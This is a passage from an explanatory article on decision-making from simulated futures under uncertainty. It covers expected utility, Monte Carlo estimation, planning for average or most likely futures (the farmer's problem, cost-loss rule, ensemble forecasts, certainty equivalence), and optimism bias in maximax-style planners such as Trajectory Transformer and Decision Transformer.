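# Choosing an action from simulated futures under uncertainty

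## Background: actions, models and simulated futures

Choosing an action from simulated futures is a method of making decisions when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. The decision-maker, which may be a person, an agency or a machine, has a model that describes how the world responds to actions. Running the model on an action produces a simulated future, which is one complete course of events that might follow. Planning researchers also call this a rollout, a term from backgammon, where players judged a position by playing it out many times with random dice. Repeated runs can produce thousands of futures for each action, some good and some bad, but the decision-maker must still choose one action. Decision theory, operations research, policy analysis and artificial intelligence have all developed methods for doing this, which do not always lead to the same choice.

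### The four steps

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the subject with the example of someone planning a long walk who has to decide whether to bring an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a nuisance, but getting soaked is worse.

1. List the actions. Here there are two: take the umbrella or leave it at home.
2. Simulate futures for each action. The model can be tiny: it rains with probability 0.6, and a walker without an umbrella gets wet if it rains.
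3. Score each future. Say 10 for a walk that is dry and unencumbered, 5 for one that is dry but encumbered, and 0 for a wet one.
4. Pick an action, using some rule that turns the scores into a choice.

Most of the theoretical disagreement concerns step four. Much of the practical trouble starts in step two.

The first three steps fill in a table with a row for each action and a column for each scenario. A scenario is one setting of the things the walker does not control. Each cell holds the outcome of one action in one scenario.

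| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

One advantage of this layout is that every action is simulated in the same weather. A walker who simulated "take" on ten wet days and "leave" on ten dry ones could not tell which action was better by comparing the results.

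The layout also works only if choosing a row does not change the probabilities of the columns. This is true here because taking an umbrella does not affect the chance of rain. It is not true in a textbook example from *One-Off Decisions*, in which a delivery robot can take a short route past some stairs, with a 20% chance of an accident, or a long route around them, with a 1% chance. In such cases each row needs its own probabilities.

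### Policies, returns, horizons and utilities

A model is always a simplification. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) says that a model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. The walker's model leaves out wind, temperature and the route, and may work just as well without them.

Many decisions take more than one step, and the rows of the table are then usually policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, rather than a fixed list of actions. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey at nine o'clock" is a policy. Over several steps, the score of a future is its return, the total reward the agent collects. Suppose a robot loses one point every second and gains 100 for delivering a parcel. A future in which the parcel arrives after 30 seconds has a return of 70.

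The horizon is the number of steps that the agent simulates or counts. If the same robot has a horizon of 20 seconds, no simulated future reaches the delivery. Every future then has a return of −20, so the robot has no reason to prefer setting off to standing still. MIT's *Decision-making under uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes a finite horizon, which counts down to a known end, from a receding horizon, where the agent acts at every step as if the same number of steps remained. An indefinite horizon has no preset limit and suits tasks that eventually finish.

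The scores are utilities, numbers that measure how much the decision-maker prefers each outcome. A standard way to find them is to assign numbers to the best and worst outcomes, then compare every other outcome with a lottery between those two. In the robot example, the best outcome (a quick arrival with no accident and no heavy protective pads) gets 100 and the worst (an accident on the long route without pads) gets 0. An accident on the short route with pads has a utility of 35, which means that the decision-maker would be indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst.

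### The expected value

The most common rule for step four is to average. Multiply the utility of an action in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, and add up the results:

EV(a) = P(s₁) · U(a, s₁) + P(s₂) · U(a, s₂) + … + P(sₖ) · U(a, sₖ)

Here a is an action, s₁ to sₖ are the scenarios, P gives their probabilities and U gives the utilities. The sum is the action's expected value, also called its expected utility because the outcomes are utilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

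The sizes of the utilities matter, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reruns the example with utilities of 8, 4 and 2 in place of 10, 5 and 0. The ranking of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4.

The delivery robot has four options, since it chooses both a route and whether to wear the pads. *One-Off Decisions* gives their expected utilities as 83 for the short route with pads, 80.6 for the short route without, 79.2 for the long route without and 74.55 for the long route with them. The short route without pads has the best single outcome, worth 100, but the second-highest expected utility.

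One argument for averaging is that, over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average gain per trial will very probably be close to the expected value. This is of limited help to someone choosing a career or a spouse, who will not get many repetitions. The more influential argument rests on two theorems that do not assume repetition, so they also cover choices made only once. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms (for instance, that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) behaves as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage later derived the probabilities as well, from preferences among acts. How much the theorems establish depends on whether their axioms are requirements of rationality, which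 philosophers dispute.

An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, but it is easily misread as a prediction. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, compare saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten lives in expectation, but has a 99% chance of saving nobody. They defend it partly by building it up from smaller gambles. Someone who would give up one certain life for a coin flip that saves five, and five certain lives for a coin flip that saves fifteen, has in effect accepted a 25% chance of saving fifteen over one life for certain. Enough trades like these lead to the original gamble. Some readers will take this as a reason to accept that gamble, and others as a reason to reject one of the earlier trades.

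Expected utility is still the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's ends rationally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on rival theories. The entry lists four ongoing challenges to expected utility: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't easily be compared, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

### Estimating the average by simulation

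With two scenarios anyone can do the sum by hand. With a model of a river basin, or of a robot arm, there are far too many possible futures to list. The usual remedy is the Monte Carlo estimate: let the model generate N futures at random for an action, and take the plain average of their returns G₁ to G_N:

EV(a) ≈ (G₁ + G₂ + … + G_N) / N

This formula doesn't include probabilities because the model has already sampled futures according to them, so likely futures appear in the sample more often than unlikely ones.

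The lecture notes *Monte Carlo error I* prove that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is neither too high nor too low on average. They also prove that its typical error is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns, a measure of how much they vary between futures. If the runs are independent and each return has variance σ², then the sum of N returns has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N, and the square root of that is σ/√N. In practice σ is not known beforehand, but the spread of the simulated returns gives a good estimate of it. In the notes' example, a million draws from a distribution with a true mean of 0.5 give an average of 0.4997 and an estimated error of 0.0005.

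Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of simulated futures, halving it takes four times as many futures, and one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as many. For the walker who leaves the umbrella at home, σ is about 4.9, so ten simulated walks give an estimate with a typical error of about 1.5, which is more than the gap between the two actions. About one time in six, a sample of ten walks will contain six or more dry ones, and leaving the umbrella will look like the better choice. With a hundred walks, a majority are dry less than 2% of the time.

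### What more simulation cannot fix

Sampling error is the difference between the average over N simulated futures and the average over all the futures the model could generate. A faster computer can reduce this error by simulating more futures in the same time, but it has no effect on three other sources of uncertainty.

One source of uncertainty is chance in the world. If it rains on 60% of days like today, a billion runs of a perfect model will show rain in about 60% of them, but we still won't know whether it will rain today. Taking an umbrella can therefore be the walker's best choice even if the day turns out sunny.

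Another kind of uncertainty is about which model is right. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.4. Then leaving the umbrella is worth 6, and the walker should leave it. But a million runs of a model that sets the chance at 0.6 will produce an estimate within about 0.005 of 4, which is precise but wrong. If there are good grounds for giving each model a weight, the walker can average over the models too. With equal weights on 0.4 and 0.6, the chance of rain is 0.5, and the two actions tie at 5.

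Under deep uncertainty, people can list the possible futures but cannot agree on their probabilities or justify them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, also applies the term to disputes about how the system works and how to value the outcomes. LaValle (2020), in *Nondeterministic vs. Probabilistic Models*, a passage on robot planning, calls it dangerous to draw conclusions by giving every scenario the same probability and averaging. The passage also shows how the best choice can depend on the probabilities, using a robot that has three actions and faces three scenarios. With probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, the second action has the lowest expected cost. With 1/10, 4/5 and 1/10, the first action does, even though the cost of each action in each scenario is the same as before.

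### Three rules, three choices

Averaging is only one way to use the table. In an example with invented figures, the organiser of a village fair must book a site before knowing the weather.

| | Sun (0.3) | Showers (0.5) | Storm (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 100 | 30 | 0 | 45 |
| Marquee | 70 | 60 | 10 | 53 |
| Village hall | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Organisers with the same model and the same simulated futures can choose different actions. One who looks for the best future in the table will find the 100 and book the open field. One who plans for the most likely future will look only at the showers column and book the marquee. One who wants the most robust action, in the simplest sense of having the least bad worst outcome, will book the hall.

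The marquee also has the highest expected value here, but that depends on the probabilities. If they were 0.05 for sun, 0.5 for showers and 0.45 for a storm, showers would still be the most likely weather, so planning for the most likely future would still lead to the marquee. But the marquee's expected value would drop to 38, while the hall's would stay at 40.

### Where people use such procedures

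The method is well suited to decisions that depend on the weather, because weather services already run many forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and these forecasts can be used as the columns of the table. In the standard teaching example from farming, a farmer must divide land among crops before knowing the season's weather.

Water planning has the same structure on a larger scale. The actions are rules for storing and releasing water, and the scenarios are years or decades of river flow. The Colorado River, which supplies more than 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland, shows the risk of relying on one estimate of the flow. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, the compact governing the river gave each of its two basins 7.5 million acre-feet (an acre-foot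 covers one acre to a depth of one foot). The negotiators relied on an estimated average inflow of about 18 million acre-feet for 1906 to 1921. Since 2000, water use has exceeded the total inflow in most years.

On 21 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Interior announced a ten-year framework for the Colorado River that does not depend on a single forecast (*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). It allows annual releases of 5 to 12 million acre-feet from Lake Powell, one of the river's two great reservoirs. The Bureau of Reclamation expects to issue new guidelines about every two years as conditions change. In the terms used above, the framework is closer to a policy than to a fixed list of actions.

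Robots run through the four steps far more often, sometimes many times a second. Many now use a world model, a model of the environment learned from data, usually by a neural network. In the usual cycle, as Zhu describes it, the robot considers candidate sequences of actions over a short horizon, predicts where each would lead, and scores each by how close the predicted end state comes to the goal. It then carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control, and the replanning keeps small prediction errors from accumulating. Alternatively, engineers can train a policy on simulated futures beforehand, so that the robot can act without searching each time. Either way, the robot depends on the accuracy of a learned model, which is least certain in situations unlike the training data. In those situations, a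 search for high scores may select actions that score well only because the model is wrong.

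## Planning for the most likely or average future

The simplest way to choose an action from many simulated futures is to find the best action for a single representative future, usually the most likely one or the average of them all. This takes far less computing than scoring every action in every scenario, and it gives everyone involved one scenario to plan around. Sometimes it also leads to the right choice. When it doesn't, the reason is usually that an ignored future was bad enough that considering it would have changed the choice.

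### The cost-loss rule

Suppose there is a 20% chance of frost tonight. Protecting a crop costs 1, and a frost would do damage worth 10 to an unprotected crop. The grower should protect the crop, because leaving it unprotected costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, twice the cost of protection. But a grower who plans for the most likely future, a night without frost, will do nothing, because protection would be wasted on that night.

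Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model. In the version that *Predictability and economic value* sets out, a user who protects pays C whatever the weather does. A user who does not protect loses L if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. With a probability p of the event, the expected cost of not protecting is pL, so the user should protect when C is less than pL, or

p > C/L

In the frost example the threshold is 0.1. "More likely than not" is the right threshold only when protection costs half of what it saves. The rule assumes that the user cares about the average cost and that protection prevents all of the damage. If it prevents only part of the damage, L should include only that part.

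Because the threshold depends on the user's costs, a single yes-or-no forecast cannot suit everyone. In an invented example, two warning services cover the same 100 nights, 20 of which have frost. The first catches 19 of the frosts and gives 24 false alarms, while the second warns less often, catching 14 frosts and giving 8 false alarms. The table gives the total cost over the 100 nights for two growers who each lose 10 in an unprotected frost.

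| | Protection costs 1 | Protection costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect every night | 100 | 500 |
| Never protect | 200 | 200 |
| Follow the frequent warnings | 53 | 225 |
| Follow the rare warnings | 82 | 170 |

The grower with cheap protection should follow the frequent warnings. The grower with expensive protection would do better ignoring all forecasts than following the frequent warnings, but can save 30 by following the rare ones. A service that published the probability of frost would let each grower set a threshold. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, give this as the reason no single forecast can be optimal for all users.

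### Likely paths and average futures

Over many steps, even the most likely future can be improbable. If a delivery has twenty independent steps, and each goes as expected with probability 0.9, the most likely path is the one with no hitches. Any particular path with a single hitch is only a ninth as likely. But there are so many paths with hitches that the probability of having none is only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the most likely number of hitches is two. A schedule based on the most likely path, with no slack, will therefore fail about 88% of the time.

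The most likely future also depends on how the planner groups the futures. If the probabilities are 0.4 for a dry day, 0.35 for light rain and 0.25 for heavy rain, the most likely scenario is a dry day. If the planner merges the two kinds of rain into one scenario, rain becomes the most likely, at 0.6, even though the forecast is the same.

The average of several possible futures may be a future that cannot happen. In the robotics paper *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle to a target. The researchers trained a controller to imitate 100 demonstrations, half passing the obstacle on the left and half on the right. The controller learned to push the block straight ahead into the obstacle.

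The reason is simple arithmetic. The researchers trained the controller to minimise its squared error, a standard choice. Call left −1 and right +1. The average squared error of a guess g is then

½(g + 1)² + ½(g − 1)² = g² + 1

which is smallest at g = 0, the middle. The same paper's alternative controller steers towards whichever demonstrated state is closer, so it commits to one side and gets the block past.

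Porcher, Carion and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* that a world model that outputs one future tends to average the possible futures, and that the result may match no valid future. Their examples are a car ahead that may brake or continue and a pedestrian who may cross or stop. In their test environment, an object that hits a wall either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, with equal probability. The average of those two velocities points straight out from the wall, but the object never moves in that direction unless it hit the wall head-on. Their model avoids this averaging by drawing separate futures at random.

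Weather forecasters face this problem with ensembles, which are sets of typically 20 to 50 simulated futures (Met Office, *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' user guide, *Basic ensemble Products*, warns that every forecast in an ensemble may contain a gale, each in a different position, while the ensemble mean shows only weak winds. *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature* describes forecasts over some continental regions that form two clusters up to 15 °C apart. The ensemble mean lies near the least likely temperature between the clusters, and the most likely temperature in each cluster can be up to four times as likely as that one.

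### The farmer's problem

Nobody would really steer into the obstacle in the examples so far. The farmer's problem, from John Birge and François Louveaux's textbook *Introduction to Stochastic Programming*, is more instructive because planning for the average looks sensible in it.

A farmer has 500 acres for wheat, corn and sugar beets. Her cattle need 200 tons of wheat and 240 tons of corn, which she can grow or buy. Beets are only for sale, and the price collapses above a quota of 6,000 tons. These are the data, as Gamma-Opt's *The farmer's problem*, a chapter of online course notes, gives them:

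| | Wheat | Corn | Sugar beets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yield (tons per acre) | 2.5 | 3 | 20 |
| Planting cost ($ per acre) | 150 | 230 | 260 |
| Selling price ($ per ton) | 170 | 150 | 36 up to 6,000 tons, 10 above |
| Buying price ($ per ton) | 238 | 210 | – |

Depending on the weather, all the yields will be average, 20% lower or 20% higher, and the three outcomes are equally likely. The farmer must divide the land before she knows what the weather will be. She decides what to buy and sell after the harvest.

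With three equally likely years there is no most likely future, so a farmer who wants to plan for just one would naturally take the average. In an average year, beets earn the most per acre until the quota is full, so her best plan includes 300 acres of beets, which yield exactly the 6,000-ton quota. She plants 80 acres of corn, exactly enough for the cattle, and wheat on the remaining 120 acres. Her profit in an average year is $118,600.

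She could do the same for a low year or a high year, or she could look for the plan with the highest average profit over all three. The table shows the profit, in dollars, of the four resulting plans in each kind of year.

| Plan (acres of wheat / corn / beets) | Low year | Average year | High year | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a low year (100 / 25 / 375) | 59,950 | 86,600 | 113,250 | 86,600 |
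| Best for an average year (120 / 80 / 300) | 55,120 | 118,600 | 148,000 | 107,240 |
| Best for a high year (183.3 / 66.7 / 250) | 47,700 | 107,683 | 167,667 | 107,683 |
| Best for all three together (170 / 80 / 250) | 48,820 | 109,350 | 167,000 | 108,390 |

This is the arithmetic for one cell, the average-year plan in a low year. Planting costs 114,400. The wheat fields yield 240 tons, of which 40 are left to sell for 6,800. The corn fields yield 192 tons, so the farmer buys the missing 48 for 10,080. The 4,800 tons of beets bring in 172,800. That leaves a profit of 55,120.

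The plan with the highest mean is not the best plan in any of the three years, so a farmer who simulated each year separately and compared only the best plan from each would never consider it. Analysts often use scenarios in this way, solving the problem once per scenario and looking for the answer that turns up most often or fares best overall. They can miss the plan that does best across the scenarios, because it may not be the solution to any of them.

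How much does the farmer lose by planning for the average year? Her mean profit is 107,240 instead of 108,390, a difference of $1,150. Operations researchers call this difference the value of the stochastic solution. Gamma-Opt's *Measuring the quality of 2SSP solutions* defines it as the expected result of the best plan for all scenarios minus the expected result of the plan made for a single reference scenario, usually the average. (Knowing the yield before planting would be worth more, about $7,016 a year.)

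The $1,150 difference in mean profit comes entirely from 50 acres, which are planted with beets under the average-year plan and with wheat under the plan for all three years. Each extra acre of beets earns $316 in a low year and $460 in an average year. In a high year, the other 250 acres of beets already fill the quota, so the extra acre's 24 tons sell at $10 a ton and the acre loses $20. Its mean profit is therefore $252. An acre of wheat earns $190, $275 and $360 in the same three years, a mean of $275. That is $23 more per acre, or $1,150 over 50 acres.

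That is only about 1% of her profit, and a farmer might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The larger error is in what she expects to earn. The solution for the average year gives a revenue of $118,600, but Bricker calculates in *SLPwR*, a set of lecture slides on the problem, that the plan's expected revenue is $107,240. The shortfall of $11,360 is about ten times the value of the stochastic solution. The average-year plan is a decent way to plant a farm, but its calculated profit is too high to borrow against safely.

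The high-year plan in the table has a mean $443 higher than that of the average-year plan. In a high year, 250 acres of beets are enough to fill the quota, so a farmer who expects one plants fewer beets, and 250 acres happens to be the best area of beets for the three years taken together. The same reasoning leads a farmer who expects a low year to plant 375 acres of beets. That plan has by far the lowest mean, though it also gives the best result in a low year. The best single year to plan for depends on the prices and the quota, and the farmer can identify it only by evaluating the plans in all three years, which planning for one year was meant to avoid.

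### Why the average year looks too good

Under the average-year plan, profit is $63,480 lower in a low year than in an average one, but only $29,400 higher in a high year. In a high year, 1,200 tons of beets are over the quota and sell at $10 a ton instead of $36, which accounts for $10,400 of the $11,360 shortfall. The other $960 comes from corn, because a missing ton costs $210 to buy and a surplus ton sells for only $150.

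The general result is Jensen's inequality. Call a function concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Roughly, each further improvement in conditions adds no more than the one before. If the profit F is a concave function of an uncertain quantity ξ, then

F(E[ξ]) ≥ E[F(ξ)]

where E stands for the expected value. The left side is the profit in the average future and the right side is the average profit over all futures.

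The proof uses the straight line that touches the graph of F at μ, the average of ξ. A concave graph never rises above such a line, so if the line has slope s, then F(ξ) ≤ F(μ) + s(ξ − μ) for every ξ. When both sides are averaged over all futures, the term s(ξ − μ) averages to zero, so the average of F(ξ) is at most F(μ).

A plan's mean profit equals its profit in an average year when profit changes linearly with yield, as it does under two of the farmer's plans. Under the low-year plan, profit rises by exactly $26,650 from the low year to the average year, and by the same amount from the average year to the high year. Profit under the high-year plan also rises in equal steps. Profit is linear under both plans because, as yields vary, the beet harvest never crosses the quota and the corn never goes from a shortage to a surplus.

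Shapiro (2003), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Approach to Stochastic Programming*, applies the inequality to an investor with a target, for whom falling short hurts more than an equal surplus helps. Suppose the investor loses 2 points for each unit below the target and gains 1 for each unit above it, and a portfolio will end up 20 above or 20 below with equal chances. In the average future it lands exactly on target and scores 0, but its expected score is (20 − 40)/2 = −10. Planning for the average future can overestimate a portfolio's expected score but never underestimate it, so the same is true of the best portfolio's score. Shapiro also considers an investor who has no target and wants the highest expected wealth. Wealth is a linear function of the returns, so only the average returns matter, and planning for the average future gives the right answer, which is to put everything into the asset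 with the highest expected return.

Planning for the average future can also make an option look worse than it is. For example, a power station might run only when the price of electricity is above its fuel cost. If the average price equals the fuel cost, the station earns nothing in the average future. In reality, it makes money whenever the price is higher and shuts down when it is lower.

### When one future is enough

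In some problems the planner can replace every uncertain quantity by its expected value and still choose the best action. Control engineers call this property certainty equivalence. The standard case has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The state of the system at the next step is

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + dₜ

where xₜ is the current state, uₜ is the control that the planner chooses, and dₜ is a random disturbance. A and B are fixed matrices. The cost is a sum of squares: the squared distance from the desired state, plus the square of the control effort, each with some weight.

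One step with ordinary numbers is enough to see why this works. Suppose A and B are both 1, control is free, and the disturbance has mean zero and variance σ². Then the expected cost is

E[(x + u + d)²] = (x + u)² + 2(x + u)E[d] + E[d²] = (x + u)² + σ²

The middle term vanishes because E[d] = 0. The last term, σ², does not depend on u, so the best control is u = −x with or without the disturbance. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, explain how the argument extends to many steps. If the total cost from tomorrow onwards is a quadratic function of tomorrow's state, the disturbance adds only a constant to its expected value. Today's best control is then a linear function of today's state, which makes the total cost from today onwards quadratic too, so the same reasoning applies to the day before.

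Even here, a planner that uses a single future chooses the right action but underestimates its cost, because it leaves out σ² at every step. Jensen's inequality still applies, but it doesn't affect the choice.

The argument fails when the cost follows different formulas in different ranges, as the farmer's profit does above and below the beet quota. Limits on the state or the control have the same effect over several steps, because a disturbance may push the system to a limit from some states but not from others. The noise then adds more to the cost of some actions than of others. Chuang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the states from which certainty equivalence still holds under such limits. In their model of a building heated and cooled through its concrete slabs, certainty equivalence holds over the whole operating range.

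Engineers often extend the idea to the model itself by fitting a model to data and then planning as if it were true. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) proves that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, the resulting loss in performance grows only with the square of the error in the model's parameters, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. In this setting, the simple method performs better than earlier methods that explicitly allowed for errors in the model.

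Certainty equivalence can also fail when actions affect how much the planner learns, even if the dynamics are linear and the noise follows a bell curve. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes such a case, in which a sensor's precision depends on the state of the system. A detour to a place with a clearer view may then be worthwhile, but a planner that treats its current best estimate as the truth has no reason to make the detour.

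### What ensemble forecasts add to decisions

Weather forecasting offers the best evidence of how much this matters in practice, because researchers can compare decisions based on one forecast with decisions based on many. They usually measure the difference by relative economic value, which is the saving from using a forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one. In the frost table, the grower with cheap protection would pay 100 by protecting every night and 20 with perfect forecasts, a possible saving of 80. Acting on the frequent warnings lowers the cost to 53, a saving of 47, so their relative economic value is 0.59. A value of 0 means that the forecast is no better than knowing how often the event usually happens.

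Almeida and colleagues started from Aardvark Weather, an AI system that produces a single forecast directly from raw observations. They added randomness to two of its components to produce an ensemble of 49 forecasts. For unusually high and unusually low values of temperature, wind and pressure, the single forecast's peak economic value had fallen to 0.07 by day ten, while the ensemble's was still 0.32. These values are for the most favourable cost-loss ratio, so many users would gain less. Some of the gain may also come from greater accuracy, because the ensemble mean's error was 11% lower than the original forecast's. The gain also varied, and for wind at ground stations the ensemble's lead was only 0.02 to 0.04 from day five on.

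Such figures describe potential value. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), which uses the same measure for icy roads, explains why. For each cost-loss ratio, it reports the value of whichever warning threshold turned out best, whereas a road manager has to choose the threshold in advance.

*Bridging the gap between ensemble forecasting and end-user needs* (Ponzano, Joly and colleagues, 2025) describes a frost tool developed at Météo-France, the French weather service, for vineyards near Bordeaux. In its example, the harvest is worth €50,000 per hectare, a night at 0 °C destroys 10% of it, and running the sprinklers costs €350 per hectare. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, the cost-loss ratio is 350/5,000, so the grower should protect the vines once the chance of frost reaches 7%. At −2 °C the loss is 30% and the threshold falls to little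 more than 2%. At a 7% chance of frost, the most likely outcome is no frost, so a grower who planned only for that outcome would leave the sprinklers off.

Because an ensemble's probabilities can be biased, the team searched archived forecasts from a 35-member ensemble for the thresholds that would have saved the most money, instead of applying these ratios directly. Over the springs of 2019 to 2023, at 20 weather stations, growers following the ensemble would have spent less than growers following a single forecast, but more than growers with perfect foresight. The team seems to have chosen and tested the thresholds on the same five years, which would somewhat overstate the ensemble's savings.

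The differences are largest when a decision today limits what is possible days later. *Multi-Day Stochastic Dispatch for Power Systems With Long-Duration Storage* (Göke, 2026) simulated 80 years of a power system loosely based on Switzerland, Germany and France, with 90% of its electricity from wind and sun. The operator must decide when to fill and empty storage that can last for days. The table shows how much more backup generation the operator needed than one with perfect foresight, under two assumptions about how long forecasts stay useful.

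| Forecasts lose nearly all skill after | One forecast | Many forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| 20 days | 5.7% | 2.1% |

Under the middle assumption of 15 days, the operator with one forecast also failed to supply 0.080% of the energy demanded, compared with a common industry standard of 0.01 to 0.02%. The operator with many forecasts never fell short. Looking more than eight days ahead did not help the operator with one forecast, presumably because the plan treats the forecast as certain even though it is mostly wrong by then.

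The study's forecasts are artificial, made by Göke by adding realistic errors to weather that the simulation had already fixed. The single forecast is one random draw from the possible futures rather than their average, so the comparison may be harsher than one with the ensemble mean would be. The benefit depends heavily on the system. With 70% wind and solar power instead of 90%, the difference in backup generation is marginal.

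*Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (2026) studied when to run a water utility's pumps given uncertain demand and electricity prices. Planning with many scenarios made the system more reliable and delayed violations of its operating limits, but the paper concludes that lower expected cost was not the primary benefit.

A better forecast also doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compared ECMWF's conventional ensemble with an AI ensemble on three tasks: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and committing to amounts of wind power in advance. The better ensemble could differ even between similar tasks, and the usual accuracy scores did not reliably predict which it would be. The paper also measured the gap between the cost a user expects from a forecast and the actual cost. The farmer's $11,360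 is this kind of gap, and a forecast can have a large one even when it leads to good choices.

Many users still prefer a single forecast. Ponzano and colleagues report that Météo-France's commercial customers rarely use its tool for looking up probabilities. Their main complaint was that they did not know at what probability they should act. Difficulty understanding probabilities was not the main complaint, which fits the Met Office's review of 25 years of research. Anyone who can put a figure on the loss can use the cost-loss rule to work out the probability at which to act.

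## Choosing the action whose best simulated future is best

Maximax, a rule from decision theory, scores each action by its highest utility in any scenario, instead of by its expected value, and picks the action with the highest score. The score doesn't depend on probabilities, so a one-in-a-million jackpot counts as much as a certain one. The village fair organiser who booked the open field was following this rule. Few people would defend maximax as a general rule, but some planning programs have followed it by accident because their designers had them search for the best future, which sounds much like searching for the best action.

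### Treating luck as a choice

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two actions, and then a fair coin flip determines what it gets.

| | Good luck (0.5) | Bad luck (0.5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Second action | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A planner that looks through all four futures for the highest return will find the 10 and take the first action. Its average return will be 0, when the second action would have averaged 5. Even the bad outcome of the second action is better than the average outcome of the first.

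A simulated future contains actions, which the agent controls, and chance events, which it doesn't. A search for the best complete future selects both, so the planner picks its first action as if it could also pick the chance events. This happens even when the model is perfectly accurate and gives the 10 its true probability. Model errors cause further trouble, which a later section covers.

Simulating more futures makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the planner draws ten random futures for each action and follows the best of the twenty. It will take the first action unless all ten of that action's futures are losses, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A planner that averages each action's futures will take the first action about 5% of the time, and less often as the number of futures grows.

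Replanning after every step doesn't help either. If the planner faces this choice ten times in a row, the best possible future is ten wins, worth 100. After a loss, the best remaining future is nine wins, so the planner gambles again. Its total over the ten rounds averages 0, while a planner that maximises the mean gets 50.

Trajectory Transformer, a planner from 2021, can make this error. It uses a neural network to predict states, actions and rewards as one long sequence, much as a language model predicts words. Its search extends several partial futures at a time and keeps those with the highest estimated returns. Each extension includes both the next action and the state that follows, so the search tends to keep futures with lucky outcomes. A similar error can occur when the outcome depends on an opponent instead of chance. Villaflor and colleagues cite a chess experiment in which a planner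 that treated its opponent as an unknown part of the environment did far worse than one that planned for an adversary.

Maximax is correct in a deterministic world because each action leads to exactly one future, so the action's maximum, average and minimum returns are the same. The standard tests for these planners were mostly deterministic or close to it, which helps explain why the problem was easy to miss.

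### Asking for a high return

Decision Transformer, also from 2021, makes a related mistake without searching. It is trained on recorded trajectories in which each step is labelled with the return the agent collected afterwards. The network learns to predict the action from the situation and this label. When an operator asks for a high return, the network produces the kind of action that went with high returns in the data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that Decision Transformer scored 267.5 on the Atari game Breakout, against 211.1 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then the usual baseline. CQL estimates the average return of each action and lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data.

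The network has learned to answer the question "which action did I take when the return was high?" By Bayes' rule, the answer is

P(a | high return) = P(a) · P(high return | a) / P(high return)

The denominator is the same for every action, so the ranking depends only on P(a) and P(high return | a). P(a) is how often the agent in the data took the action, which may be unrelated to how good the action is. P(high return | a) is the chance that the action's return reaches the threshold for "high". Unlike the expected return, it doesn't depend on how low the return is when the action misses that threshold.

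Suppose the data for the two-action example come from an agent that chose at random. If the operator asks for a return of 10, the network will take the first action every time, because only that action has ever produced a 10. If the operator asks for 6, it will take the second action every time. But an operator who doesn't already know the odds can't tell that 6 is the better request.

Other methods imitate every trajectory whose return reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 10, the imitator's average return is 0, which is worse than the random agent it learned from, which averages 2.5. The imitator averages 2.5 with a threshold of 6 and 3.33 with a threshold of 4.

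### Tests in simulated traffic

Villaflor and colleagues tested both kinds of agent on a toy driving problem. The agent's car follows another car along a straight road for ten seconds and earns reward for distance, with a penalty of 100 for a crash. The car in front speeds away half the time and brakes hard at the last possible moment the other half. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen.

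Their own planner, SPLT, uses two separate models. A policy model generates ways in which the agent's car might drive, such as following closely or hanging back, and a world model generates ways in which the traffic might respond. There are at most 16 of each, so the planner can simulate all 256 combinations. It then chooses

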